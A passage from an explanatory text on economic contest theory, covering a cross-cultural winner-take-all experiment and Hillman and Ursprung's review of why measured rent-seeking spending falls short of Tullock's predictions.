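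This is consistent with the theory that a strong enough favourite gains more from a contest than from an even split. The obstacle to settling may be the terms, since a favourite that refuses half of the prize might accept a larger share.

### A contest in 13 societies

Most contest experiments use students from a single country. Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*, recruited 3,371 people from places including Egypt, Japan, Lebanon, Spain and the United States. Each played six rounds against other members of their own society.

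Two people played a winner-take-all game. Each had some money and chose how much of it to invest in trying to take the other's. Both lost what they invested, and whoever invested more took the money the other had left. If they invested the same amount, each kept their own remaining money.

On average, people invested 64 percent of their money and expected their rivals to invest 57 percent. Average investment ranged from 59 percent in the Turkish Cypriot community to 69 percent in Egypt. In every society, people invested more than they expected their rivals to.

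These figures cannot show whether people overbid in a lottery contest. In Jin and colleagues' game, it makes sense for a player to invest slightly more than they expect the rival to. A loser keeps nothing, so a player gains nothing by conceding, and the response curve has no falling part, where an underdog would spend less to limit its losses.

Jin and colleagues tested whether people compete harder in societies that value honour, meaning a reputation that one must defend. People invested more in societies where they thought others valued honour highly, but the relationship was weak. Individuals' own honour values made no significant difference. People who invested more in the contest also contributed more in a separate cooperation game, so high investment did not indicate a generally uncooperative person.

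### Tullock's puzzle

Outside the laboratory, people and organisations appear to spend less than the models predict. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, explain that from at least 1972 Tullock thought spending on rent seeking in the United States was about an order of magnitude smaller than the benefits at stake. This gap put the practical importance of his own theory in doubt.

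Spending on rent seeking is hard to measure. A politician who benefits from creating a rent has little reason to publish what people spent to obtain it. Many of the resources used, such as executives' time and social connections, do not appear in any lobbying account. Researchers have looked for indirect signs instead, such as the number of lawyers in a population or of expensive restaurants and golf courses in a capital city. These may show where rent seeking is common, but not what fraction of a rent it uses up.

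Estimates like Posner's assume that competitors together spend the full value of the rent, so they can't help answer Tullock's question. Estimates also depend on what researchers count as rent seeking. Cowling and Mueller obtained high estimates for the United States and Britain in 1978 partly because they counted private advertising.

#### Hidden rents

Tullock's favourite explanation was that voters in a democracy punish politicians who openly hand out money. Politicians therefore use disguised methods, which cost the public more but give the recipients less. In Tullock's example, a government that wants to help bus drivers subsidises routes with few passengers, which increases the demand for drivers, instead of simply raising their pay.

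Suppose that this policy costs taxpayers 25 million, of which the drivers gain 10 million and the rest pays for running nearly empty buses. The drivers will lobby for a prize of 10 million, so they will spend little compared with the cost of the policy. The other 15 million is also wasted. Social costs can therefore be high even when lobbying is low, and a researcher who compares lobbying with the whole subsidy will underestimate the share of the actual rent that the drivers used up.

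In his theory of interest groups, Gary Becker argued, more favourably, that taxpayers resist wasteful transfers most strongly, so political competition should leave only relatively efficient ones. Hillman and Ursprung object that this omits lobbying itself from the social cost. They also cite work by Toke Aidt showing that Becker's argument requires every group to be organised. Taxpayers who do not recognise a policy as a wasteful transfer are unlikely to campaign against it.

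#### Free-riding

Tullock's other explanation was that groups usually do the lobbying, and their members would rather let others pay. Suppose two groups of 100 firms want opposite regulations, each firm has 1 million at stake, and each decides for itself how much to contribute. The group models predict that each group will spend 250,000 in total. The combined 500,000 is 0.5 percent of the 100 million that the winning group gains. If the members of each group acted together, the two groups would spend 50 million between them.

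This could easily account for a gap of the size Tullock saw, but only if the groups are badly organised, and trade associations exist partly to collect contributions from their members. Hillman and Ursprung also acknowledge that rising marginal costs can make larger groups spend more, so they regard the effect of group size as an empirical question. Laboratory experiments cast some doubt on the explanation too, because small groups spent more than individuals.

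#### Political institutions

Hillman and Ursprung conclude that the missing rent seekers are mostly in autocracies. An autocrat can give favours openly and to particular people, so individuals compete for private benefits and neither of Tullock's restraints has much effect. They point to case studies of African autocracies, communist countries and the privatisations that followed communism, in which people routinely sought favours from those in power. They also describe widespread corruption in democratic India, so elections alone do not prevent it.

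These cases support the claim that rent seeking is more open and more common under some governments than others. But without a comparison of total spending with the value of the rents, they cannot show that dissipation is closer to the models' predictions where rent seeking is more open and common.

Even in democracies, some contestants may value the prize for non-financial reasons. Hillman and Ursprung mention wealthy candidates who spend their own fortunes to win office for its status and power. Comparing their spending with the salary would suggest overdissipation, just as comparing the bus drivers' lobbying with the whole subsidy suggests that little of the rent has gone to waste.
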